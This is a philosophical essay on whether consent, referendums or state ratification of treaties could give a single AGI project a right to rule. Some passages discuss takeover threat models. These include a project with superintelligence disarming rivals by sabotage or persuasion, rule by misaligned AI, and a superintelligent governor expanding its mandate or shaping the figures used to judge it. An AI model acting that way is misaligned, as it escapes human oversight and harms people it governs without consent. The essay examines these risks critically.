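# Actual, Tacit and Hypothetical Consent as Grounds for the Authority of a Single AGI Project

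## What a single AGI project is and why its authority needs a ground

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do. A single AGI project is a company, government or coalition that alone develops and controls AGI, either because the law forbids everyone else to try or because nobody else has caught up. No such project exists, but some researchers have proposed founding one, and some think one could arise without being planned.

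If such a project kept its lead, it could govern people who never agreed to its rule, most of whom would have had no say in whether to build it. Philosophers have long asked what gives any government the right to rule, and the best-known answer is the consent of the governed. Consent comes in several forms, from a signature to the agreement a reasonable person would have given if asked. Whether any of these forms could give a single AGI project the right to rule depends partly on what kind of ruler it would be.

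### The forms a project could take

A single AGI project could arise because one company reaches AGI first and stays ahead, or because a government takes over the work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a case where the United States centralizes AGI development in one project under its direct control. The legal basis could be the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to make companies accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of supplies the project needs. In practice, those powers might stop anyone outside the project from training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day.

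In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill favours a project that a coalition of several governments, mostly democracies and including the United States, would sponsor and oversee. He compares it with a global project led by the United Nations. He counts an AI as AGI only if it does the work more cheaply than the people it replaces, at every level of expertise. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* mentions other plans modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, on the European physics laboratory CERN, or on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill also takes Intelsat as his model.

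A project could be the only one in the West and still have a rival in China. It would not be single in the full sense, but the arguments about it also apply to a project that is. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that centralizing Western development would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. The paper accepts that a well-designed project could have checks and balances, and could let outside companies sell access to its models. But those arrangements would rest on policy alone, whereas competing companies have to keep selling their products to survive. A project could go back on its policies, most easily if it had no rival anywhere.

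MacAskill rates his coalition as more legitimate than a project of the US government alone and less legitimate than a UN-led one. That ranking sounds right, but he doesn't define "legitimate", and the definition matters a good deal if the project is going to govern anyone.

### How the first project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, argues that the first project to build AGI could grow into a de facto world government without anyone setting out to create one.

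The argument starts from control over the AI itself. If alignment is achievable, meaning that developers can get an AI to pursue the aims they choose, then someone has to choose those aims. The developers will write a constitution or model specification, a document that sets out how the AI should behave. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say over this document, including unclear cases and amendments. A board with that power controls the AGI and, by default, the later systems that the project builds, but it does not yet rule over any people.

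The project could also gain power quickly. AGI could do the work of AI researchers, and if each advance sped up the next strongly enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion, in which AGI leads within a short time to superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Unless others acted quickly to check it, the project would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine that it could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army in very little time, disarm every other military without bloodshed, and keep others from building superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. They admit that this list is speculative.

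From that point the project decides what happens to everyone else. It might give power back, for instance by publishing the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or handing them to political leaders. But that would be the project's choice, and people would keep the power they got back only as long as the project allowed it.

All this depends on the size of the explosion. MacAskill and Hadshar tie the outcome to how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts and how far the project can manage without outsiders. Nobody yet knows any of these things, and MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that the evidence does not rule out an explosion that is extreme on every count. The kind of organisation matters too. A company is the least likely candidate, since its own government starts with far more hard power and can monitor or seize it. A government has no such power above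 it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until they got access to the model weights. A coalition would be harder to threaten, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful states outside. So outsiders would have the least chance of checking a coalition, although MacAskill ranks it above a national project for legitimacy.

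The note treats world government as one of several possible outcomes. Progress may hit bottlenecks, allowing competitors to catch up and existing governments to cope. A misaligned AI may take over, or countries may agree on a sensible joint response. The note is presented as work in progress, part of a line of research that its authors do not plan to continue. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill adds that he has grown more hesitant about an international project since first writing about it, partly because he now gives more weight to a fairly muted intelligence explosion. A muted explosion would weaken the most important step in the argument for world government.

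A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *Thoughts on AGI and World Government* objected that AGI leads to rule by AI whether or not its makers align it. On this view, a board that believed itself in charge would be mistaken, or would soon turn into something other than human, so people would have to consent to rule by a machine. MacAskill and Hadshar assume that people keep control, and even on that assumption it is hard to say whether consent can ground the project's authority.

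### Power, permission to coerce and the right to be obeyed

A de facto world government has power but may have no authority. Power is the ability to get others to act as one wishes, if necessary by threats and offers. De facto authority is power that people obey, whether or not its holder has a right to it. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, most theorists add that at least some subjects, perhaps only the officials, must believe the ruler has a right to rule, but Thomas Hobbes thought that obedience under threat was enough. A project that disarmed every army overnight would have power immediately, but it would have de facto authority only when people began to obey it.

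Legitimate authority is authority whose holder has a right to rule, and accounts differ on what that right includes. On the weakest account, the right is only a permission to coerce. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of an army that occupies territory after a just war. The army may be morally justified in using force on the inhabitants, but they need not owe it obedience and may even be justified in trying to escape.

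A right to be obeyed goes much further. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Morality does not require that particular limit, but if the legislature has authority, drivers have a duty to keep to 55 because the legislature chose it, and they would have had a duty to keep to 50 if it had chosen 50. Philosophers call such a duty content-independent because it comes from who gave the order, more or less regardless of what the order was.

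Suppose an AGI project cuts the power to a laboratory whose unsafe AI is about to escape its makers' control. Most people would allow that, just as they would allow any bystander who could reach the switch to do it. But the emergency would not justify the project in telling the laboratory's neighbours how much tax to pay. This matters because much of the argument for a single project is about safety. Forethought wants at least a short monopoly on AGI so that the developer has time to slow down and can ban especially dangerous uses. Such reasons may well make it permissible to stop rival developers, but they do not yet give anyone a general duty to do what the project says.

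People's belief that the project has a right to rule would not give it that right either. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean, roughly, that subjects regard their rulers as entitled to rule. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, objects that on such a view a state could make itself legitimate by indoctrination or mind control. MacAskill and Hadshar list persuasion among the tools of a project with superintelligence, so the objection applies more strongly to such a project than to the states Simmons was writing about.

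### Why a good project would still lack a right to rule

Simmons's main point is that justifying an institution differs from showing that it is legitimate. Justifying the state means answering the anarchist by showing that some realizable kind of state is morally acceptable and that living under it is better than any feasible life without a state. Legitimacy concerns a particular state and the particular people it rules. Simmons defines it as a state's exclusive right to impose binding duties on its subjects, together with the rights to have them comply and to use coercion if they don't.

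Simmons compares the state to a business. A firm can be efficient, generous and useful, and treat its willing clients very well, but it has no right to make you a client or send you a bill without some prior interaction between you. Simmons thinks the same is true of states, even though they solve many problems that firms cannot. He finds the same structure in the work of Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who defended a minimal state. An outside power might impose on a people exactly the kind of state that Nozick thought justified, but without consenting clients that state would have no more right to enforce justice than a group of its own subjects. A single AGI project that cured diseases and kept the peace would be in much the same position. Its achievements would be a good reason to want it to exist, and perhaps to accept its rule, but they would not show that anyone had accepted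 it.

Immanuel Kant would have connected the two questions more closely. He held that nobody's rights are secure outside a civil society under law, so each person has a duty to enter one, and anyone who stays outside injures the others simply by leaving them insecure. Simmons replies that a lone outsider is a minor threat to a society that is already secure, and that a duty to join some civil society is not a duty to obey the particular one that claims you. The first half of this reply is weaker for AGI, because a single outside developer who trained an unsafe superintelligence might endanger everyone. That danger is a large part of why people want a single project. But very few organisations could train such a system. A farmer in Bolivia poses no such threat, so Kant's reasoning would give the project a claim against potential rivals but not against most of humanity.

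The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), poses another challenge. On this account, one party normally has authority over another if the second would better act on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first party's directives than by relying on her own judgement. A project could pass this test for many people if its AI knew best. But it would have authority only over the people, and on the subjects, for which obedience gave better results. Anyone who finds the business comparison convincing will also ask why being right about what is good for you should put somebody in charge of you.

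### Why philosophers turned to consent

That reaction rests on a view about people. Locke's *Second Treatise on Government* describes a natural condition in which people are free to act as they choose within the limits of natural law, without anyone else's permission. They are also equal, so nobody has more power or jurisdiction than anybody else. Authority means that one person's orders bind another. If no one has it by nature, someone must confer it, and only you can put yourself under orders without violating your freedom. Consent does this in roughly the way a promise does, except that you take on more than a fixed duty, because you give the ruler the power to create new duties for you later.

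On Locke's view, consent is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient, because no one can authorise a ruler to destroy, enslave or deliberately impoverish the people. Consent also gives a ruler authority only over the person who consents. Simmons concludes that a state is either fully legitimate or fully illegitimate towards each individual it rules. A single AGI project could thus have a right to direct the engineers who signed up to it and no right to direct people who did not. Few existing states meet so strict a standard, and the philosophical anarchists conclude that few or none are legitimate. A single AGI project has an advantage over those states because it does not exist yet, so someone could still ask for people's consent first.

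Raz distinguished three ways consent might bear on legitimacy. First, it may be a necessary condition, so that a ruler without consent has no right to rule. Locke, Nozick and Simmons all hold some version of this view. Second, legitimacy may depend on something else that only a ruler with the consent of the governed can achieve. For example, ruling rightly might require knowing how people fare, and people might tell the truth only to rulers they have accepted. Consent would then be a reliable sign of legitimacy but not its source. Third, a legitimate ruler may be one whose subjects have an obligation to consent, whether or not they do.

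The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Kant and the American philosopher John Rawls under the middle description, because they count only the agreement that people would give in ideal conditions. The fit is loose, since Raz describes a ruler who has people's consent, while Kant's and Rawls's theories require only that people would give it. The encyclopedia places the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that a refusal can be wrong and therefore have no effect, under the last description. Some philosophers doubt that a theory still belongs to the consent tradition if it doesn't require anyone to have agreed to anything.

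Actual consent is consent that a person or state has in fact given, and it may be express or tacit. The table gives an initial definition of each form.

| Form | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Consent stated by a word, signature or other act whose purpose is to consent | A patient signs a form before an operation |
| Ratification | The formal act by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty | A union's negotiators shake hands on a pay deal, which binds the union only after its members vote for it |
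| Tacit consent | Actual consent that people give by silence or conduct, where others properly understand it as agreement | The chair of a board proposes a date and asks for objections, and nobody speaks |
| Hypothetical consent | Agreement that people did not give but would give under specified conditions | A surgeon operates on an unconscious crash victim who would have said yes |
| Hypothetical consent behind a veil of ignorance | Agreement that people would give to rules without knowing which position in society they will hold | A child cuts the cake without knowing which slice she will get |
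| Normative consent | Estlund's term for authority that holds as if people had consented, because refusing would be wrong | A nurse at a road accident tells a bystander to press on a wound; he refuses, and her instruction binds him anyway |
| Subsequent consent | Consent that people give to an authority after it has begun to rule | A hiker takes charge of a lost group without asking, and that evening the others agree that she should go on leading |

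Ratification fits Locke's argument less easily than the other kinds of actual consent, because it is states that ratify treaties, and Locke's free and equal parties are individual people.

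## What valid consent requires, and whether billions of people could give it

A person's consent to a ruler creates authority only if it is valid. Most of the conditions for validity come from ordinary agreements. *Ballots as Signatures*, Ward's unpublished draft on voting, compares consent with promising and summarises Keith Hyams's list of four ways in which consent can fail. A person's alternatives may be too bad, especially if somebody is coercing her. She may not realise that her act counts as consent, or may have false beliefs about its consequences. She may lack the general competence to consent to anything. Or she may have no authority, moral or otherwise, to agree to that particular thing. The other party must also be entitled to make the offer.

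### Competence

A surgeon cannot rely on the signature of a six-year-old or a delirious patient. Usually a parent or relative decides for them, because the operation can't wait and the relative has a duty to act for the patient's good. Locke did not think this power extended to politics. He held that a father's consent to a government binds only the father, and that his children choose for themselves when they grow up.

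Parents could likewise consent to an AGI project's rule for themselves but not for their children, and people with severe dementia might never be able to consent. The project could still protect both groups, as any decent government would. But if its rule became permanent before the children grew up, they would lose the choice that Locke reserved for them.

### Information about a power nobody can foresee

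If a landlord knows that a flat will be destroyed in a month and doesn't tell the tenant, the tenant has not agreed to what he gets. But valid consent can't require knowing everything that will follow. Anyone who accepts an authority agrees to follow orders it has not yet decided on, as an army recruit does when she enlists without knowing where her officers will send her. If this ignorance invalidated consent, nobody could consent to any authority.

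In ordinary life, a shared understanding of the limits fills the gap. Ward imagines a man who promises, on the way into a bar, to have his friend's back. Neither spells out what this means. For these two, it may mean praising the friend when he flirts with someone, but it doesn't cover joining a brawl the friend starts, because the friend knows the man would never have agreed to that. The recruit also knows roughly what armies do. Nobody has such an understanding with an AGI project. If people agreed to let it "manage the arrival of superintelligence", some might think they had agreed to a ban on dangerous experiments, and others that they had put it in charge of the economy. Ward thinks that people who know they interpret things differently need more explicit agreements. For the project, that would mean a charter listing its powers, but the drafters could list only the powers they had thought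 of.

The difficulty grows if AI does much of the governing. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. To see what happens without that assumption, Rost imagines a superintelligent AI with a defined job in government, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve it, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also supposes the AI at least tries to do its job.

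Even under these favourable conditions, people might be unable to judge its reasons. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people cannot see the reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could inspect every step and still not follow it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept its workings secret. This was a problem of opacity, which disclosure would have solved. A 200-page judicial opinion that almost nobody finishes is not incomprehensible in Rost's sense, because a diligent reader thinks in broadly the same way as the judge and could follow it. Rost expects a superintelligent governor to be incomprehensible as a rule, since its advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

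Rost examines the imagined arrangement under six headings and finds structural failures under four of them. Better institutions might repair two of these failures, the tendency of the AI's remit to spread and the danger of relying on a single system. Rost thinks the other two need new political theory to explain how a ruler can justify itself to people who cannot follow its reasons, and how people can be free of domination by something permanently far more capable than they are. Rost expressly excludes world government from the imagined case, so a single AGI project that had become a world government would be harder to defend.

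A project with a human board could avoid this problem only by giving up much of the benefit of having a superintelligence. People could understand the board's own reasons, but the board would take advice from its AI. Unless it rejected all the advice it couldn't understand, it would issue orders it couldn't explain.

Patients agree to operations they could not describe, and voters elect governments without reading the budget. We still think their consent counts, so it seems unfair to require more understanding from people who consent to an AGI project.

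The reply is right about patients and voters, but it works for them because outsiders can check the surgeon's or the government's work. A patient can get a second opinion from a doctor who gains nothing from the operation. If it goes wrong, a court can hear testimony from other surgeons, and the surgeon's power over the patient ends with the operation anyway. Voters can see whether they are better off and can throw the government out. Rost makes a similar point about central banks. Few citizens understand monetary policy, but a legislature with economists on its staff can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. These checks are also fairly independent, so a bank that explains itself badly may still have to answer to a committee. Under a superintelligent governor, they would all weaken together, because each depends on outsiders being able to judge the governor's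 work. Such a governor might even shape the figures people used to judge it.

A person can consent to a power whose decisions she can't foresee, provided that others can judge it independently and she can withdraw her consent. For example, a volunteer in the first human trial of a drug knows that nobody can tell her what it will do to her, but the trial has an end and she may leave early. People could similarly consent to an AGI project with a short fixed term, if outsiders kept the power to end it. Rome appointed its dictators for no more than six months, and Cincinnatus, whom Rost takes as the classic example, resigned in 458 BC after sixteen days. But Rost adds that the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage over other Romans was limited and he had to live among them afterwards. A project with a decisive strategic advantage might keep a promise to step down, but nobody could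 force it to. Agreeing to permanent and unlimited rule by such a project would mean accepting whatever it later decided, with no way to withdraw.

### Duress and bad alternatives

A mugger who gets your wallet by threatening you does not come to own it. But a terrible alternative does not always make consent void, although Hyams's list comes close to implying that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives counterexamples. People pay for health insurance because they dread being ill without it, and soldiers who promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives seem to owe it to the enemy to keep the promise. A patient with a burst appendix has no tolerable alternative to surgery, yet her consent is valid.

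The patient with the burst appendix differs from the mugger's victim because the surgeon did not cause the danger she faces. If he had poisoned her and then offered the antidote in return for obedience, her consent would be invalid. An AGI project could be in either position. If reckless rivals were about to release an unsafe superintelligence and the project offered protection, people's fear of the rivals would not invalidate their consent. If the project had helped to create the danger by racing, or threatened to cut off the electricity in towns that refused, it would look much more like the poisoner.

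The surrendering soldier fits this test badly, because the enemy he makes his promise to is the one threatening him. Perhaps his promise counts because soldiers on both sides are safer when surrenders hold. But he promises only to stop fighting, which is much less than accepting the enemy as his government. Hobbes went further and held that people who promise to obey a power that threatens them create an authority as legitimate as one they set up by agreement. On his view, a project could disarm the world first and collect valid promises afterwards. This view turns conquest into consent too easily, and it would also make valid any treaty that a state signed under threat.

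### An act that means yes

An act can be consent only if the person could reasonably know that others would take it that way. Signing for a parcel, for example, is not consent to terms printed inside it. By this standard, very few people have consented to a government. George Klosko, in *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation*, names naturalised citizens as the most notable exceptions, and officials and soldiers who swear oaths as possible ones. An AGI project's staff might also consent to its authority if their contracts included such a term. Its customers would not do so just by clicking "accept" on a chatbot's terms, although Locke thought that mere residence could count as consent to a government.

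Voting looks more promising. Ward argues that it sometimes amounts to consent, depending on what people in a society take a vote to mean. A voter who wants a say without accepting the regime avoids the resulting obligation only if she can make her non-acceptance clear to others. The libertarian writer Aaron Ross Powell is more sceptical, because a voter may just be choosing the least bad outcome, like a man who gives his wallet to a mugger. If voting and staying at home both count as consent, it is also hard to see what would count as refusing.

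A ballot on an AGI project would therefore have to make clear that voting yes meant accepting the project's rule. Voting no would also have to make some difference to the voter, or the vote would be closer to an opinion poll than to consent.

### Who may make the offer

When the chair of a board proposes a date and nobody objects, the silence counts as agreement. In the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer's variation, a window washer comes into the boardroom, proposes the same date and asks for objections. The directors' silence does not count as agreement this time, because the window washer has no standing to put the question to them.

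The chair had that standing only because the board already had authority and had given the chair a role. Brilmayer objects to basing political authority on tacit consent because, if silence counts as consent only when the proposer already has authority, consent can't explain where that authority came from.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection applies to express consent as well. This is partly right. If you sign a lease with a man who doesn't own the flat, your signature gives him no right to the rent. An AGI project that declared itself ruler of an island and told the islanders to accept its terms or leave would likewise be setting conditions on land it didn't own. But if every director answers the window washer by saying "Tuesday suits me," the directors have agreed with one another, and it hardly matters who suggested the day. The objection is therefore strongest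 when a proposer treats silence as a yes or penalizes refusal.

Defenders of consent can also reply that the boardroom is the wrong setting. In a state of nature there is no government, so nobody has a chair's privileges and anyone may propose creating one. The encyclopedia gives the example of a persuasive person who stands up amid the chaos, proposes that everyone form a political body, and asks people to raise any objections without fear. Locke's theory begins similarly, with an agreement people make before any government exists, and later consent only renews the authority they created. There is no world government today, so perhaps anyone may propose one, including a company that builds AI.

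This reply gives the project only limited help. Most people already live under a state, and if that state has legitimate authority over its citizens' taxes and defence, they may not be free to hand those matters to somebody else. People are freer to accept the offer if Simmons is right that few states have such authority, so the reply works best for those who are most suspicious of governments. The persuasive speaker also cannot punish anyone who objects. A project would be in the same position only while it was too weak to rule, and even then only if it did not use its AI to manipulate the audience.

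### What nobody can sign away

Some agreements are invalid because of their content. A man who agrees to help poison his neighbour has no duty to do so, since consent to something seriously immoral creates no obligation. Hobbes gave rulers far more power than Locke did, but even he held that people cannot give up their right to preserve themselves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. So a unanimous vote of humanity could not authorise an AGI project to kill whoever got in its way. On Locke's view, such a vote could not give the project absolute power either.

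Nor can anyone sign away another person's freedom, so however many people said yes, each of them would have spoken for one person.

### The arithmetic of a world vote

Suppose that the project met all these conditions and held a referendum in every country before it had power over anyone. Everyone understands what a yes vote means, nobody feels threatened, and 99.9 per cent vote yes. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion, and its projection for July 2026, reported in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), is 8.3 billion. On either figure, the 0.1 per cent who refuse would be more than 8 million people.

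That calculation counts everyone as a voter, including babies. According to the UN data in *How many children under 5 worldwide?*, about 2.4 billion people were under 18 in 2025, or 29 per cent of everyone alive, which leaves 5.8 billion adults. If all the adults voted and 99.9 per cent said yes, 5.8 million would have refused, and 2.4 billion children would have had no vote.

Children make up a larger share of the population in some countries than in others. *Population Age Structures of Countries* (Chamie, 2026) lists Chad, Mali, Niger and Somalia among the countries where the median age is 16 or lower. An adults-only vote in any of these countries would exclude more than half of the population.

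The vote would also leave out people not yet born. Population and birth-rate estimates for 2026 in *All countries*, from the French demographic institute INED, imply about 128 million births a year in Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, or roughly 350,000 a day. In about seventeen days, births in those regions would add as many people who had never agreed as there were adults who had refused. The UN expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. By then, most of today's adults will be dead, and nearly everyone alive will have been a child or unborn at the time of the vote.

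The project could ask each person on her eighteenth birthday whether she consents to its authority. This would fit Locke's view that children should make this choice for themselves once they grow up. But for the choice to be real, the project would need a way to leave alone anyone who refused, and it would have to offer this to each year's new adults for as long as it ruled.

Unanimity is out of reach even among the adults. If each of *N* adults says yes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them say yes is *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

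P(everyone agrees) = *p*^*N*

If each of 5.8 billion adults independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the probability that nobody refused would be about 0.3 per cent. Real voters influence one another, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a free vote of billions would almost certainly produce some refusals.

Rost mentions researchers who hold that developing superintelligence without the explicit consent of humanity would be an impermissible imposition. If this requires every human being to consent, any one person could block development. Requiring the consent of only nearly everyone avoids that problem, but then there must be some justification for letting them decide for the rest.

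### Why a majority cannot consent for everyone else

Suppose a city of a million people and a village of a thousand vote together on whether to drain the village's lake, and the city's residents easily outvote the villagers. The villagers will want to know who decided that the two places were a single electorate.

Locke deals with this problem in sections 95 to 99 of the *Second Treatise*. In his account, each person first agrees individually to form one community, and so takes on an obligation to the others "to submit to the determination of the majority". His reasons are partly practical. A body has to move in one direction, and if every decision needed everyone's agreement, illness, business and differences of opinion would soon end the community. Members may expressly agree to require more than a bare majority. But anyone who does not join remains as free as before.

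A majority's power thus comes from an earlier agreement that every member made. A world referendum on an AGI project would have no such agreement behind it, because humanity has never formed one political body in Locke's sense, and the members of the United Nations are states, not individuals. Raising the threshold from half to two-thirds, or to 99.9 per cent, would leave fewer people on the losing side, but it would not give the winners a right over them. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, whom Ward quotes, was stricter than Locke and held that the only legitimate government would be a direct democracy that acted unanimously.

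People who take part in a vote may be accepting its result, if everyone understands that taking part means this. But a villager who votes against draining the lake may only be trying to save it, and one who stays at home in protest has accepted even less.

Some democratic theorists give a different answer that doesn't depend on the minority's consent. They hold that majority decisions have authority, within limits, because deciding by majority treats every citizen as an equal. This may be a better argument for obeying a majority than anything in Locke. But it rests on equality rather than consent, and it still doesn't show that the city and the village, or all the countries of the world, ought to decide together.

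### Why the project cannot leave the refusers alone

Under Locke's rule, the project could govern only those who consent and leave everyone else as they were. Voluntary organisations such as Amnesty International routinely do this, but it is much harder for states. Philosophical anarchists such as Simmons argue that no state demands obedience from all and only those who have consented to it, and that perhaps none could.

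Exempting people who refuse would be even harder for an AGI project, because its main purpose would be to stop others from building dangerous AI. A laboratory that refused to join and won an exemption would be one that the project existed to stop. Setting aside a territory for refusers would not help much, because the project would have to inspect it for computers powerful enough to train a superintelligence, and the people there would then live under at least one of the project's laws.

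Most people who refused consent would not have a laboratory that could train dangerous AI. If the project only prevented dangerous training, it would rarely give them orders, just as safety rules for nuclear reactors require little of people who don't own one. The project might affect their wages or the price of computers, but foreign governments also affect people who are not their subjects. A project that controls less therefore needs consent from fewer people. It might not need consent at all to stop the few who could build something catastrophic, just as it would not need consent to cut the power to an unsafe laboratory.

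Someone who agrees to let an authority ban dangerous training has not agreed to any wider powers it may later gain. Rost describes three ways in which a superintelligent authority could outgrow its mandate. Legislatures that see how well it performs may give it responsibility for one subject after another. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers and win approval afterward because it succeeded. And since most problems overlap, it can often find a reason to expand from one field into another.

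The most extreme case is the de facto world government that MacAskill and Hadshar describe. A person who refused to be governed by it would still depend on it for her living and her safety. Even if it exempted her from a few rules, it could not leave her in the position she was in before it existed.

### Consent as a matter of degree

A test of consent that no government of any size could pass may be too demanding. In her doctoral dissertation, *Legitimacy and democracy*, the philosopher Amanda Greene (2014) defends a standard that is easier to meet but still requires actual consent. She argues that a political order is legitimate to the degree that its subjects widely consent to it because they judge that it governs well, which she calls "quality consent". Consent that people would have given under ideal conditions doesn't count, and neither does actual consent given for other reasons.

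Greene differs from Locke and Simmons mainly in treating legitimacy as a matter of degree. If 99.9 per cent of people had accepted a project, it would still have no authority over the other 8.3 million on Simmons's view, whereas on Greene's their refusal would make it somewhat less legitimate. She can also deal more easily with a growing population, since each generation can form its own view of how the project is doing.

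Her standard is hard for a new project to meet, though, because people can't judge the performance of a government that has not yet governed anyone. A referendum held beforehand would mostly record their hopes. The project would have to start ruling to earn quality consent, and by the time people had formed a judgement it might be too strong to remove. Greene thinks democracies are legitimate because their institutions respond to popular approval and disapproval. By that reasoning, an AGI project would need something similar, such as elections to its board or regular votes on whether it should continue, and its subjects would need reliable ways of finding out what it had done. Rost's doubts apply here too, because people can't give an informed verdict on results that only the project's own AI can assess.

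Greene's standard also provides a weaker justification for authority over a person who has looked at the project's record and thinks it governs badly. She can see that most people disagree with her and that a widely accepted government is better than one that rules by fear, but it is harder to see why their approval should oblige her to obey.

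## Ratification by states

Because asking every adult in the world for consent is close to impossible, an AGI project could instead ask every government, as treaty negotiators routinely do. States have used treaties to ban chemical weapons and to phase out the gases that damaged the ozone layer. There are only about two hundred states, so the project could collect their answers before it had power over anyone.

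### How a state agrees to a treaty

Most of the rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers written agreements between states that are governed by international law.

An important treaty usually goes through several steps. Negotiators settle a text, which two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt at an international conference. Adoption does not yet bind any state. Representatives then sign. If the treaty requires ratification, signing commits a state only to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it decides whether to ratify. Meanwhile, the government seeks whatever approval its own constitution requires. Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, but the Senate refused to approve it, so the United States never joined the League of Nations, which the treaty created. A state that gets approval ratifies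 the treaty by handing over a formal document, and must comply with the treaty once it is in force.

Other governments don't have to check how a state approved a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can represent their states without proving that they have the authority to do so. If a state later claims that its leader broke its own law by agreeing to a treaty, it can escape the treaty only if the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamental. This makes sense between governments, which can't easily check what happens in one another's parliaments. But it means that a ratification can be valid even if the country's people had no part in it.

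The United Nations lists 119 parties to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law. Customary law is unwritten and comes from what states regularly do because they think the law requires it.

### Outsiders, threats and leaving

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that hasn't joined it (a "third state") without that state's consent. The third state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but others may presume that it agrees to a right until it indicates otherwise. So if Bolivia hadn't joined an AGI project's treaty, the treaty could grant it a share of the profits while it said nothing, but could forbid it to train AI models only if it expressly accepted the ban in writing.

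India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids other members from having them. When both tested bombs in 1998, many governments condemned them and some imposed sanctions, but the tests did not breach the treaty because neither country was bound by it. Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty rule can still bind non-members if it later becomes customary law.

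Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if it was obtained by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. Article 51 does the same for consent obtained by threatening a state's representative personally. The Czechoslovak president Emil Hácha faced both kinds of threat in Berlin in March 1939, when he signed his country over to Germany after hearing that German aircraft would otherwise bomb Prague. A state tricked into a treaty can lose its right to object by acting as if the treaty were valid, but this rule doesn't apply to coercion.

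At the conference that wrote the Convention, a group of mostly developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well. They got only a separate declaration condemning such pressure. A treaty that a poor country signs for fear of losing its export markets is therefore normally legally valid.

Leaving a treaty can be harder than joining it. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw if the treaty allows it or if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no provision for withdrawal, Article 56 rules it out unless the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give a year's notice. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause. The UN replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed.

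### Whether a government's yes is its people's yes

The argument from ratification to authority runs as follows.

1. A government speaks for its people in dealings with the rest of the world.
2. So when a government ratifies a treaty that sets up an AGI project, its people have consented to the project's authority.
3. When enough governments have ratified, the project has authority over everyone.

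Dictatorships are the obvious difficulty for the idea that governments can consent on behalf of their people. Suppose a dictator ratifies the treaty, and in return the project supplies an AI system that reads his citizens' messages and identifies dissidents. It would be absurd to tell an imprisoned dissident that she had consented to the project. Yet international law treats the dictator's ratification the same as Denmark's, since every state has the capacity to make treaties.

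We often hold countries to treaties that dictators made. If a dictator makes peace with a neighbour and then falls, the new government can't justify restarting the war by saying that nobody asked the people. The treaty still binds because peace is valuable and the neighbour has relied on it, and neither reason implies that the people consented.

If the treaty counted only the ratifications of democracies, nobody would consent for people who live under dictators, including about 1.4 billion people in China. Some people also lack a state that others recognise. Taiwan has an elected government and makes most of the world's advanced chips, yet it cannot join most treaties as a state.

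Even in a democracy, the government's consent may not be the people's. A dissenting minority raises the same problem as in a world referendum, although ratification looks stronger than a world vote to the many citizens who would say they have agreed to majority rule within their own country. But a representative can consent only within her mandate. A solicitor who has your authority to settle a boundary dispute can't use it to sell your house. Voters who chose a government for its policies on housing and hospitals have not obviously asked it to put them under a new ruler.

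In section 141 of the *Second Treatise*, Locke argues that a legislature cannot transfer its power to make laws, because it holds that power only by delegation from the people. In section 217 he adds that a ruler or legislature that delivers the people into subjection to a foreign power dissolves the government. On his view, then, even fairly elected parliaments could not ratify a world government without going back to the people.

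Ireland has done something like this since a Supreme Court ruling in 1987, by putting major European Union treaties to a referendum. Irish voters rejected the Treaty of Lisbon in 2008 and accepted it the next year, with about a third still voting against. This practice addresses the complaint about mandates but doesn't satisfy the third who lost. It also helps that a country can leave the Union, as Britain did in 2020.

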